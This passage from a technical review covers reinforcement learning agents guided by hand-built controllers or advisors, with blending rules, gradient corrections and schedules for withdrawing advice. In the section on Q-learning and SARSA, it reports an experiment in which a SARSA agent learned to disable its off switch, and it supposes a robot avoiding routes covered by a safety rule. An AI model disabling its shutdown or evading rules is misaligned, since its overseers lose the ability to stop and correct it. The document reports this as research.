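where the designer chooses λ_max and C. With λ_max = 5 and C = 1, an error of 2 gives λ = 4.3, so the controller supplies 81 per cent of the command. An error of 0.1 gives λ = 0.48 and a share of 32 per cent. The agent uses the error from the previous step, because it can't calculate the current one until it has seen the next state.

The size of δ grows with the scale of the rewards, so C has to change with it. Rare rewards cause a worse problem. If an untrained agent predicts zero reward and receives none until it first reaches the goal, its error is zero until then, and the formula gives it full control before it has learned anything.

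CORE-RL can also provide a stability guarantee from control theory. If the designer has a rough model of the machine, standard methods produce a controller that keeps it near a target state despite disturbances of limited size. Cheng and colleagues treat the learned command as one more disturbance. They prove that if the model's errors and the learned commands both have known limits, the machine settles into a region around the target and stays there throughout training. The size of this region has one term for the model's errors and another for the learned commands. Increasing λ shrinks the second term in proportion to 1/(1+λ) but does not affect the first.

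### Results on three control tasks

Cheng and colleagues tested CORE-RL mainly with DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous commands.

The first task was to balance a pole on a cart. The controller was based on a model whose mass and length were wrong by about 60 per cent, and the researchers ran each value of λ six times. A λ of about 4 gave the best results. Smaller values led to high variance and poor reward, while larger ones reduced the variance further but left the agent little room to improve on the controller. The cart stayed within a smaller region as λ grew, consistent with the guarantee. Training the agent to imitate the same controller first, or penalising departures from it in the learning objective, gave worse results.

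The second task used recordings of five cars following one another along eight miles of public road. The agent controlled the fourth car and had to save fuel without colliding. The hand-built controller was crude and had only three outputs (accelerate, brake hard or do nothing). The best λ was about 5. Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor results at low λ to a shortage of data, since an agent with more freedom has more commands to try. That suggests the best λ would fall if the agent could train for longer.

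In the third task, a racing simulator with 29 sensor readings, the weight based on prediction errors did best and clearly beat both the controller and unadvised DDPG. The unadvised agent never finished a lap with two other learning algorithms, so the researchers report no racing comparison for those algorithms.

At the optimal λ of 4 or 5, the controller supplied 80 to 83 per cent of every command. This optimum is therefore evidence about tasks that a simple controller can already mostly perform.

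### Adding a correction to the controller's command

*Residual learning* leaves the controller at full strength and adds the learned command to it:

u = u_prior + u_L

If the controller outputs 1 and the learned correction lies between −1 and 1, the final command can be anything from 0 to 1. That is a wider range than CORE-RL allows at λ = 4, though the robot still can't turn left.

*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) adds an agent's learned commands to those of an ordinary feedback controller. The controller handles the part of a task that engineers can solve in advance, such as moving a gripper to a position, and the agent learns to deal with friction and contact. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) tested the same approach in *Residual Policy Learning* on six simulated manipulation tasks with noisy sensors, faulty models or badly calibrated controllers. It consistently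 improved on the original controllers and solved long tasks with rare rewards in which reinforcement learning alone failed.

However, a feedback controller may counteract the learned correction. For example, if the controller holds the robot on the centre line of an aisle and the agent learns to swing left around a pallet, the controller steers the robot back harder the further left it goes. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024) note in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* that this can limit how well residual methods perform.

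Later work still adds a learned correction to a base command, but changes where the base command comes from. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), the base is a policy learned from demonstrations, so nobody has to write a controller. On legged robots, *Residual MPC* (2025) adds learned corrections to a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the robot. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) deals with base policies that choose their commands partly at random. Its agent estimates the value of the whole executed command, because the correction alone no longer determines what the robot did.

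### Multiplying two bell curves

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, which appeared in a robotics journal in 2023, apply the product rule to continuous commands. The controller's command becomes the mean μ_E of a Gaussian with spread σ_E, and the learned policy has mean μ_L and spread σ_L. The density of a Gaussian at command a is proportional to exp(−(a−μ)²/2σ²). Multiplying two of them adds the exponents, and collecting the terms in a gives

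−½(1/σ_L² + 1/σ_E²)a² + (μ_L/σ_L² + μ_E/σ_E²)a + constant

A single Gaussian has the exponent −a²/2σ² + μa/σ² + constant. The product is therefore another Gaussian, and matching the terms gives its variance and mean:

1/σ² = 1/σ_L² + 1/σ_E²

μ = (μ_Lσ_E² + μ_Eσ_L²) / (σ_L² + σ_E²)

Suppose the controller outputs 0.8 with a spread of 0.1, and the learned command is 0.2. The result depends on the learned spread:

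| Learned spread | Combined mean | Combined spread | Controller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.098 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.089 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.071 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.045 | 20% |

The mean equals CORE-RL's average with λ = σ_L²/σ_E², so the second row corresponds to λ = 4. But here the two spreads determine the weight, separately for each command and in each state. In a familiar aisle, for example, a robot can give more weight to its learned steering command and more weight to the controller's speed command.

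An earlier version, *Multiplicative Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2020), used geometric pooling, with exponents of 1−α on the learned policy and α on the controller. At α = 0.5, the mean is the same as for the plain product, but the variance is twice as large. During training, α fell from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agent had learned. Once α reached 0, the controller no longer protected the robot for the rest of training. After training, the robot still fell back on its controller wherever several separately trained policies disagreed.

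### Where the two spreads come from

The method works only if the spread of the learned commands is wide where the agent lacks experience. A single policy's spread doesn't meet this condition, because Rana and colleagues train with soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping its commands varied. The spread therefore reflects how much the agent explores rather than how much experience it has.

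They therefore train ten policies from different random starting points, each on its own samples of the shared experience. The combined variance is the average of the ten variances plus the variance of the ten means. If two policies each have a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.1, the combined spread is 0.1, and fusing the result with the controller from the example above gives a command of 0.5. If their means are instead 0 and 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the combined spread rises to 0.22 and the fused command moves to 0.70, closer to the controller's. At the very start of training, all ten networks output similar values near zero, which makes the agent look more certain than it is. Rana and colleagues found that this passed after a few updates.

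The method estimates the controller's spread by adding simulated sensor noise to the robot's readings many times and measuring how much the controller's output varies. A well-designed controller hardly reacts to such noise, so its spread would be close to zero and the learned policy would never influence the combined command. To prevent this, the method sets a minimum spread, σ_d. In practice, this minimum nearly always exceeded the measured value, so the controller's spread was effectively a constant chosen by hand, and σ_d works as the advice weight.

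σ_d needs careful tuning. In a navigation task with commands between −1 and 1, values from 0.5 to 1 worked best. With much smaller values, the agent learned nothing, because the controller chose almost every command and the agent never found out what its own commands would do. The agent also learned nothing with values above 1, because the controller had too little influence to guide it to the goal.

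### Navigation and reaching

Rana and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks with ten runs each. In the first, a wheeled robot had to cross an arena full of obstacles and received a reward only at the goal. Its controller modeled the goal as attracting the robot and obstacles as repelling it, which kept the robot safe but made it oscillate or get stuck. In the second, an arm with seven joints had to reach a point while keeping its *manipulability*, its ability to move easily in any direction, high. The controller moved the hand in a straight line and did not account for manipulability. The table gives each method's largest improvement over the controller.

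| Method | Navigation | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Controller Fusion | 116% | 282% |
| Multiplicative Controller Fusion | 109% | 229% |
| Residual learning | 95% | 110% |
| CORE-RL | 42% | Did not learn |
| Penalty for departing from the controller | 21% | Did not learn |

Bayesian Controller Fusion was scored with the learned policy acting without the controller, so the scores measure what the agent had learned. In navigation, its lead over the older schedule was small. The gap was larger in reaching, which fits the algebra above, since the best behaviour in that task was further from the controller's and methods that keep the agent close to the controller could not learn it. In a separate navigation test with one fixed start and goal, Bayesian Controller Fusion finished training without a collision, while every other method that used the controller had several.

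The quality of the controller mattered more for safety than for learning. A controller that drove straight at the goal and ignored obstacles ran into things, but it still helped the agent learn, though more slowly. A controller that issued random commands gave no help.

### Trials on real robots

Rana and colleagues then moved the policies from simulation to real robots without further training. A wheeled robot drove two routes through a cluttered office. For comparison, they ran a standard navigation program they had tuned for the robot.

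| System | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 274 s | 277 s |
| Learned policy alone | Collided | Collided |
| Tuned navigation program | 263 s | 258 s |
| Bayesian Controller Fusion | 135 s | 117 s |

In places unlike its training arenas, the learned policy reversed erratically and failed. The ten policies disagreed there, so the fused command followed the controller. On a real arm, the fused system reached its target in 98.2 per cent of trials, the same as the controller, and its manipulability was about a third higher. The learned policy alone succeeded in 78.6 per cent. The office results come from two routes with one reported time each, but on both machines the fused system combined the speed or skill of the learned policy with the reliability of the controller.

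### Later tests: a race track and a polishing robot

Cramer and colleagues retested both methods on a simulated race track, where the controller followed the centre line slowly and never left the road. They compared the two methods with their own algorithm, CHEQ, which averages commands as CORE-RL does but sets the weight according to how much five separate value estimates disagree.

CORE-RL and Bayesian Controller Fusion earned about as much reward as the basic version of CHEQ but left the track far more often during training. The settings that gave them high reward also gave the agent nearly full control. For Bayesian Controller Fusion, a good value of σ_d, the controller's spread, in one task does not indicate a good value in another. The chosen value for the race was 6, although anything above 1 had ruined learning in the navigation task. The higher value probably worked because the race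 rewarded speed at every step, so an agent could learn it with hardly any guidance.

On ten unfamiliar tracks, two versions of CHEQ completed 97 and 95 per cent of their runs, compared with 100 per cent for the slower controller. In the failed runs, the agent handed over to the controller, which could not save the car. A controller that is safe on its own can still fail when it takes over in a situation its own driving would never have produced.

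The method has since worked on hardware. In *CHEQ-ing the Box*, Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025) used it to train a robot arm to polish a curved workpiece with a steady force and speed, starting from an untuned controller. In simulation, CHEQ broke the safety limits 56 times during training. An unrestricted SAC agent broke them more than 6,000 times, and a SAC agent whose attempts ended at each violation failed to learn the task.

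On the real arm, CHEQ learned to polish well in eight hours with five failures. The agent's share of the command settled at about 0.2, equivalent to λ = 4 in CORE-RL's formula, partly because the hardware settings were cautious. Early in training, the weight changed sharply from one step to the next and made the tool chatter against the surface, a problem that hadn't been apparent in simulation. Cramer and colleagues smoothed the weight by averaging the uncertainty over ten steps.

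### When the two sources want opposite things

All these methods blend commands, and blending two good commands can produce a bad one. Suppose a pallet blocks the middle of the aisle. The controller steers left around it with a command of −0.6, and the robot has learned to steer right around it with a command of 0.6. Either command would work, but their equal average is 0, which drives the robot into the pallet. With λ = 4 the command is −0.36, a weaker left turn that may still clip the pallet's corner.

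Multiplying the Gaussians gives the same mean but with false confidence. If each source has a spread of 0.2, the product has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.14. The combined variance depends only on the two spreads, so the result is just as narrow when the sources conflict as when they agree. Suppose any command beyond 0.3 in either direction clears the pallet. A command drawn from either source alone would clear it about 93 per cent of the time, but one drawn from the product would clear it about 3 per cent of the time. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that averaging two confident, opposing sources could produce unsafe behaviour.

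This failure can occur when the ten learned policies agree closely with one another but differ from the controller. If they disagree among themselves, the learned spread widens and the controller takes over. A designer can test for the failure by checking whether independent errors could explain the gap between the two sources. If both were estimating the same command with independent errors, the gap would have a spread of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. The actual gap of 1.2 is more than four times that, which suggests that the robot should pick one source and follow it until it has passed the pallet.

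Another remedy is to let the learned policy have more than one peak. In *Active Improvement of Control Policies with Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model*, Girgin, Pignat and colleagues (2020) multiply a sum of several Gaussians, learned from human demonstrations, by a stabilising controller. The product is again a sum of several Gaussians, so it can keep separate peaks. If the robot has learned that both −0.6 and 0.6 are good, multiplying by a controller centred on −0.6 leaves almost all the probability on the left-hand route. The method doesn't help a robot that has learned only the right-hand route. In their example, multiplying by the controller made the movements more stable, but some still hit obstacles until the robot received more demonstrations.

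Newer methods for robots have not solved this problem. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) averages the commands of several policies, each trained in simulation for a different version of the machine, and shifts the weights towards the policies whose simulated machine best predicts the real one's behaviour. Its guarantee covers prediction errors but not stability, and two experts' commands can still cancel out in the average. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) avoids blending by having its agent choose either a force command or a position command for each direction of movement, so the two can't contradict each other. Both commands are learned, however, and the paper does not show that an agent can choose as well between its own command and a hand-built controller's.

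## Updating the agent correctly when the advisor influences its actions

When the warehouse robot combines its learned policy with the designer's rule, it makes some moves that it would rarely have chosen alone, and it has to learn from the results. Every learning algorithm relies on an assumption about how the agent chose its actions. An advisor can break that assumption without causing a visible error, and the consequences differ between policy-gradient methods, Q-learning and SARSA.

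### Why an ordinary policy gradient drifts

In each state, a policy-gradient agent has a score z for every action and turns the scores into a policy with a softmax. After taking action a and collecting the return R, it changes each score z_b by a small learning rate times

R × ∂ log π_L(a)/∂z_b = R × (1[b = a] − π_L(b))

where 1[b = a] is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The formula assumes that the agent drew a from π_L.

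Suppose left, straight and right all earn 10 points at a junction, so the robot has nothing to learn there. Its learned policy, π_L, is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If it acts alone, the changes cancel on average. With advice of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) under the product rule, it draws its moves from the combined policy, π, which is (0.13, 0.84, 0.03). If it still uses the formula above, the average change for move b is the learning rate times 10 × (π(b) − π_L(b)). Before multiplying by the learning rate, this is +4.4 for straight, −3.7 for left and −0.7 for right. The robot comes to prefer going straight only because the advisor made it do so more often, and the drift continues until it rarely chooses another move. If every move lost 10 points, the signs would reverse and the robot would learn to avoid the advised move.

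In tests by Plisnier and colleagues, even PPO, a widely used and fairly robust policy-gradient algorithm, diverged when a few directives overrode its actions.

### Putting the advice inside the policy

The Actor-Advisor of Plisnier and colleagues fixes this by making the advice an input to the neural network that represents the policy. The network computes π_L from the state, multiplies it by the advice and rescales the result. The agent draws its action from this output and differentiates the same output when it learns. For softmax scores, the log-probability of the chosen action is

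log π(a) = z_a + log π_E(a) − log Σ_c exp(z_c)π_E(c)

The middle term does not depend on the scores, and the derivative of the sum's logarithm with respect to z_b is π(b). The gradient is therefore

∂ log π(a)/∂z_b = 1[b = a] − π(b)

This is the ordinary formula with π in place of π_L. At the junction where all moves are equally good, the average change is zero again. When the robot goes straight there, the score for straight rises by 10 × (1 − 0.84) = 1.6, compared with 10 × (1 − 0.40) = 6 under the ordinary formula.

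Under a directive, π is 1 for the forced action and 0 for the rest, so every term of the gradient is zero. The robot learns nothing about its choice in that state, and its learned policy stays the same. Under neutral advice, π equals π_L, so the gradient is the ordinary one. Plisnier and colleagues derive these two cases. For all other advice they give no proof, but their experiments suggest that the agent still finds a local optimum.

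Yang and colleagues, whose safety rules use the same product, give a more general argument. They point out that the combined policy is itself differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies to it. Updates computed from the combined policy therefore follow the slope of the expected return. The argument extends to soft advice, but following the slope can still end at a local optimum.

The correction matters less in the many algorithms that subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the state's average return, from R. The two gradients differ by π_L(b) − π(b), whichever action the agent took. On average, the updates therefore differ by that amount times the mean of R minus the baseline, which is zero if the baseline is exact. The correction matters most for agents that learn from raw returns, as the Actor-Advisor does, or whose baseline is still inaccurate.

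### Tests of the corrected gradient

The docking robot described earlier needs about 100 forward moves to reach its charging station, and it receives no reward on the way. Plisnier and colleagues gave the same two directives to an agent with the corrected gradient and to one with the ordinary gradient, and the corrected agent performed better. They published learning curves without scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

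The five-room transfer test described earlier is weaker evidence for the correction. The advised agent learned fastest, but no advised agent in this test used the ordinary gradient, so the result shows the benefit of the advice and not of the correction. The formula does suggest why the agent that continued from the old policy struggled. When one move has a probability near 1, the agent hardly ever tries another, and each update after the usual move is close to zero.

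In another experiment, the advisor was a DQN that learned the task from the agent's own experience. The agent and advisor together learned faster than PPO and another actor-critic method, and early in training they also outperformed a DQN acting alone.

Experiments on *action masking* give clearer figures. Masking gives impossible actions a probability of zero and leaves the others unchanged, which is the product rule with advice of ones and zeros. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved that differentiating the masked policy gives a valid policy gradient. They trained PPO agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, using either the corrected gradient or the ordinary one. The table gives the share of the 500,000 training steps that the agents needed to reach a return of 40, averaged over four runs.

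| Map size | Corrected gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| 10 × 10 | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| 16 × 16 | 11.5% | 30.6% |
| 24 × 24 | 18.4% | 49.1% |

The ordinary gradient still led to good policies. Its final return was 38.5 on the largest map, against 40 for the corrected gradient, and on the smallest map its return of 59.6 was higher than the corrected gradient's. But its policy changed much more sharply between updates. This fits the algebra, since PPO's baseline limits the drift but leaves extra noise. In the full version of the game, *Gym-μRTS* (2021) reports a clear advantage for the corrected gradient.

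### Recording the proposed action

A designer can also keep the ordinary gradient and treat the advisor as part of the environment. The robot draws a move from π_L, which the advisor may replace, and stores the move it *proposed* with the reward that followed. If the robot proposes "left" and the advisor sends it straight, it learns what happens when it proposes "left" at that junction.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses this method for a drone whose safety filter corrects dangerous commands, and states that on-policy algorithms must store the uncorrected command. *FAITH* (2026) describes the same arrangement for PPO. Storing the executed action and then using its probability under π_L is an error.

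This method suits directives and the mixture rule, where the robot can draw a proposed action from the learned policy before the advisor acts. Under the product rule, the robot draws a single action from the combined policy, so it has no separate proposal to store.

For a mixture, the designer can also differentiate the combined probability. The result is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

(1 − w)π_L(a) / π(a)

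which is the probability that the action came from the learned policy and not from the advisor. With w = 0.5 at the junction above, this factor is 0.83 when the robot turns left and 0.33 when it goes straight.

### Q-learning and SARSA under a wrong directive

Value learners normally store the executed action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if they stored a different action, they would assign outcomes to actions the agent never took. When they store the executed action, what they learn about the advisor depends on how they value the next state.

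The earlier two-state example from Plisnier and colleagues shows the difference. The agent can take one point immediately or move to a second state, where a wrong directive makes it lose 10 points instead of gaining 10. Rewards are not discounted.

Q-learning values the second state by its best action, so moving there appears to be worth max(10, −10) = 10. The agent therefore moves there and loses 10 points every time. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it values the move at −10 and the agent learns to take the 1 point instead. A policy-gradient agent reaches the same decision because it compares the returns it received, 1 and −10.

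Q-learning makes this mistake only if the agent already expects the 10 points. If the directive applies from the start and all values begin at zero, the winning action's value stays at zero. Moving on then also appears to be worth zero, so the agent takes the one point. The mistake can occur when the directive is introduced late or applies only part of the time, or when the initial values are too high.

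If the wrong advice is soft, whether SARSA learns to move on to the second state depends on the probability p that the combined policy picks the winning action there. Moving on has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p), which exceeds one point when p is above 0.55. The agent can therefore avoid the second state early in training and return to it once its learned policy is strong enough to outweigh the advice.

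*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves a general version of the result. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning converges to the values of the task without the advisor, however the advisor changes the agent's actions. SARSA accounts for changes to later actions but ignores changes to the current one, and in some tasks it has no stable solution.

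Their experiments show that awareness of the advisor has a drawback. In one grid task, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. SARSA learned to disable the switch, but Q-learning did not. A warehouse robot trained with SARSA could similarly come to prefer routes where the designer's rule does not apply. That is useful if the rule is wrong, but dangerous if the rule keeps the robot away from people.

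The choice of learner should therefore depend on whether the advice is permanent. If a directive will stay in force, SARSA or a policy gradient accounts for its effect on future rewards. If the designer plans to remove the directive, Q-learning's values are the right ones for an agent acting alone. SARSA's value of −10 would then be out of date, and an agent that avoids the second state would get little experience to correct it.

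### Values for actions the agent never tries

Q-learning is guaranteed to learn the correct values only if the agent keeps trying every action, and strong advice prevents that. The problem is worse when a neural network estimates the values, because the network also produces estimates for actions it has no data on. Suppose the advice makes the robot always go straight in clear aisles, and its network values a left turn there at 12 points, more than any delivery can earn. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning passes a false value of 10.8 back to the step before. A robot acting alone would soon try the turn and correct the estimate, but the advised robot keeps going straight, so it never gets the data to correct it.

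Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. They trained pairs of agents to control a simulated one-legged robot. Both agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one chose the actions. The other performed far worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps recorded by an expert. It soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

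Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same effect across 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than three quarters of the states, on average. Switching to SARSA updates did not solve the problem. When the second agent generated 10 to 20 per cent of its own training data, the gap between the agents shrank substantially, and at 50 per cent it disappeared.

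These percentages do not translate directly into an advice weight, because the agent's own data came from games it played alone. In a mixture with w = 0.5, the learned policy chooses ten moves in a row only about once in 1,000 tries, so the robot seldom observes the results of following its own plans. Letting it complete some deliveries without the advisor would better match the experiment's conditions.

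### What wrong soft advice costs

Advice that gives every action a nonzero probability need not change the best combined policy the agent can reach. Suppose the advice for two actions is (0.9, 0.1), but the second action is better and the combined policy should be (0.1, 0.9). The advice has odds of 9 to 1 and the target has odds of 1 to 9, so the learned policy must have odds of 1 to 81, or about (0.012, 0.988). In general, the learned policy must be proportional to the target divided by the advice.

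A policy-gradient agent can reach the target odds of 81 to 1 because its scores can take any value. A value learner is more constrained because its scores are estimates of reward. With a softmax at temperature τ, those odds require a gap of 4.39τ between the two values. If the second action is really worth one point more than the first, the value learner cannot reach the target until τ falls to about 0.23.

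Wrong advice also slows learning. If the actions earn 0 and 1 points, the average corrected update is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the combined probability of the better action. For an untrained agent, π starts at 0.5 without advice and 0.1 with it, so π(1 − π) starts at 0.25 without advice and 0.09 with it. With a small learning rate, the advised agent needs twice as many updates as the unadvised one to raise π to 0.9. If the advice is (0.99, 0.01), it needs about nine times as many.

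### Dependence on the advisor

Correct advice can slow learning in the same way. Suppose the advice is (0.99, 0.01), the first action is right, and the untrained agent's learned policy is (0.5, 0.5). The combined policy is (0.99, 0.01), so the agent looks competent before it has learned anything. It makes ten such decisions without an error 90 per cent of the time. Without the advisor, it would choose at random and succeed 0.1 per cent of the time.

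The corrected gradient does little to close this gap, because its average update is proportional to 0.99 × 0.01, about a twenty-fifth of an unadvised agent's. The ordinary gradient would teach the learned policy to copy the advisor whenever returns are positive, including when the advice is wrong.

Even with full training, the agent does not learn the policy it would have learned alone. Yang and colleagues note that the learned part of their agent adapts to make the *combined* policy optimal. For example, if the advice were (0.9, 0.1) and the best combined policy were an even split, the learned policy would be (0.1, 0.9). Removing the advisor would then leave the agent strongly biased towards the second action.

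Agents trained with action masks can lose much of their performance when the masks are removed. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments, the return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) report a complete collapse in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Their best-performing type of network scored 45.6 with masks and −0.9 after they were removed, although the same network trained without masks reached 43.9. In an easier task, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.3. The gradient for a masked action is always zero, so these agents had never learned when each action was possible. Soft advice leaves some gradient, so its effects should be milder.

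Zabounidis and colleagues reduced the dependence on masks by also training the network to predict which actions the mask would allow. The agent scored 43.2 in Craftax when it used its own predictions instead of the masks. The warehouse robot's designer could similarly train the robot to predict the rule's advice, which would help if the rule relies on a sensor that only the test building has.

Another remedy is to penalise the agent whenever the advisor overrides it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that such a penalty improved training when the agent had to balance a pendulum or stabilise a drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results from a penalty proportional to the square of the correction's size. A penalty teaches the agent to agree with its advisor, so it suits safety rules that the designer trusts, but it would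 entrench the mistakes of a rough rule of thumb.

Depending on the advisor does no harm if the advisor will always be there. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a permanent safety filter it knows nothing about can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. If the designer intends to remove the advisor, the advisor has to lose its influence while the agent is still learning, so that the learned policy has time to take over.

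## Reducing the advisor's influence as the agent improves

An advisor is most useful at the start of training, when the agent knows nothing, and most likely to hold the agent back near the end. A designer who wants the agent to eventually act alone must decide when and how fast to lower the advice weight. The designer can fix a schedule in advance, lower the weight when tests show that the agent has improved, or let the agent learn the weight together with its policy. The weights described earlier for hand-built controllers, which follow the agent's prediction errors or the spread of its commands, also change during training. But they depend on the agent's uncertainty, and an uncertain agent may still earn more reward than its advisor.

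### Fixed schedules

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, combine value addition with a schedule in policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The advisor awards points for actions, such as half a point for going straight in a clear aisle, and the agent learns a second function, Ψ(s,a), alongside its usual values. Ψ(s,a) estimates how many advice points the agent will collect from now on if it takes action a. Apart from occasional random moves, the agent chooses the action with the highest

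Q(s,a) + ξΨ(s,a)

The advice weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/N after each attempt, so it reaches zero after N attempts.

The advice points never enter Q. Once ξ is zero, the agent is an ordinary SARSA learner, and it converges to the best policy under the usual conditions, such as continued exploration. The advice has affected only the experience the agent gathered before then. This holds even for bad advice, as long as ξ reaches zero before training ends.

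The schedule determines how long bad advice does harm. In the loop of clear aisles described earlier, driving around forever was worth 5 advice points and no real reward, while leaving to make a delivery was worth about 3.5 points of real reward. A robot that has learned these values leaves the loop once 5ξ is less than 3.5, which happens when ξ falls below 0.7. It reaches that point on the third attempt with N = 5 and on the seventeenth with N = 50.

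Behboudian and colleagues first tested PIES on a 2-by-2 grid. When the advisor awarded points for moving away from the goal, the agent still learned the shortest route. Points for moving towards the goal helped only a little, because an unadvised agent also solved the task within a few attempts. Good advice sped up learning more clearly on a 20-by-20 grid and in pole balancing, but the researchers did not test bad advice on those larger tasks.

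On the small grid, they tried several values of N for each kind of advice and used N = 5 for the bad advice and N = 50 for the good. A designer rarely knows beforehand how good the advice is, and would not use advice known to be bad. The right N also depends on the task, as the larger Frogger game had already suggested. The two larger tasks here needed 100 and 200.

### The flaw that led to PIES

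Harutyunyan and colleagues had claimed that their learned potential leaves the best policy unchanged if it starts at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the argument. At step t, the agent receives the bonus

γΦ_{t+1}(s′,a′) − Φ_t(s,a)

where Φ_t is the current estimate of the potential. The later terms cancel, as they do for a fixed potential, and what remains is −Φ_t(s,a), the potential at the moment the agent acts. The claim relied on the potential at the start of training, Φ₀, which is zero. By the time the agent has learned anything, Φ_t is not.

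The agent learns Φ from the negative of the advice points, so −Φ equals Ψ. The values it learns are therefore Q + Ψ, the same values PIES uses when ξ = 1. The older method is in effect value addition with the advice always at full weight. It works well with good advice, the only kind in the original tests. With the bad advice on the two-by-two grid, the agent never settled on the shortest route, even when it explored more.

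Adding Φ_t back when the agent chooses an action corrects the error, and the corrected agent found the shortest route despite bad advice. But good advice slowed it down. With good advice, Φ becomes more negative as the agent learns, so the correction takes away more than the earlier bonuses added and discourages the advised actions.

Even a valid guarantee may not help in practice. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) tested ordinary potential-based bonuses on 29 simulated robot tasks and found no improvement over training on the task reward alone. Agents trained only on the benchmarks' hand-designed heuristic rewards did better, although nothing guarantees that those rewards lead to the best policy. The paper's own method trains two policies, one on the heuristic reward and one on both rewards, and gives the task reward more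 weight whenever the second policy falls behind the first. It had a 62 per cent chance of beating the heuristic-only agent but has no proof of convergence. These experiments concern rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about advice on actions.

### Withdrawing the advisor when performance allows

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the schedule with a choice before each attempt. The agent chooses to follow either its own values or the advisor's for the whole attempt, then records the return. This choice is a *bandit problem*, a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown.

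Standard solutions assume that each option's average payoff stays the same, but the agent's return rises as it learns. Satsangi and Behboudian give the example of an advisor that always earns 0.5 on average and an agent whose return starts at zero and rises by 0.01 each time it gets a turn, up to a limit. If the limit is 0.95, the agent overtakes the advisor after 50 turns, but its average return does not pass 0.5 until about its 100th. A bandit rule that gives the agent one attempt in twenty would take about 2,000 attempts to reach that point. In their 1,000-attempt simulation, a standard rule that mostly chose the option with the higher average stayed with the advisor.

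They propose three alternatives. Lazy PIES tosses a fair coin before each attempt and drops the advisor permanently once the advisor's average return falls below the agent's. It never drops the agent, so the agent can always go on to find the best policy, but a few unlucky attempts can eliminate a good advisor.

Racing PIES also tosses a coin, but it forecasts future returns before dropping an option. A small neural network fits a curve to each option's past returns, and a constraint on its weights keeps the curve from falling. The forecasts give an upper limit on each option's future average return, and past returns give a lower limit. Racing PIES drops the advisor when the advisor's upper limit falls below the agent's lower limit. The third rule, UCB-PIES, uses the same forecasts but always follows the option with the higher upper limit, so a good advisor can control more than half of the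 attempts.

The forecasts depend on questionable assumptions. The method treats successive forecasts as independent, although each uses nearly the same data as the one before. It also assumes that the agent improves only when it takes a turn itself, although useful advice works by giving the agent better experience to learn from.

The most informative test used a 20-by-20 grid with 100 points for reaching the goal in one corner. The advisor led the agent to a nearer corner worth only 5 points. With the standard bandit rule, the agent kept collecting the 5 points. With UCB-PIES, it found the 100-point goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and with Racing PIES it took longer. When the advice was good, agents using any of the three new rules learned faster than the unadvised agent, and they recovered when the advice pointed directly away from the goal. UCB-PIES also sped up learning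 in Pong, where the advisor was a trained DQN. Satsangi and Behboudian published these results as curves without scores.

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) has the advisor act for the first h steps of each attempt and the agent act for the rest. In one version, h covers almost the whole task at first. It is reduced each time the two together reach a set level of performance in an evaluation, until the agent acts from the start. A second version picks h at random for each attempt and needs no evaluation.

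The benefit is clearest when one mistake ruins an attempt. Suppose a delivery requires the right move at each of ten junctions. A robot that picks among three moves at random succeeds about once in 59,000 (3¹⁰) attempts. If an advisor brings it safely to the tenth junction, the robot finds the last move in three attempts on average. The robot then takes over from the ninth junction, where it again has only one new move to find. Continuing backward this way, it learns the whole route in about 30 attempts.

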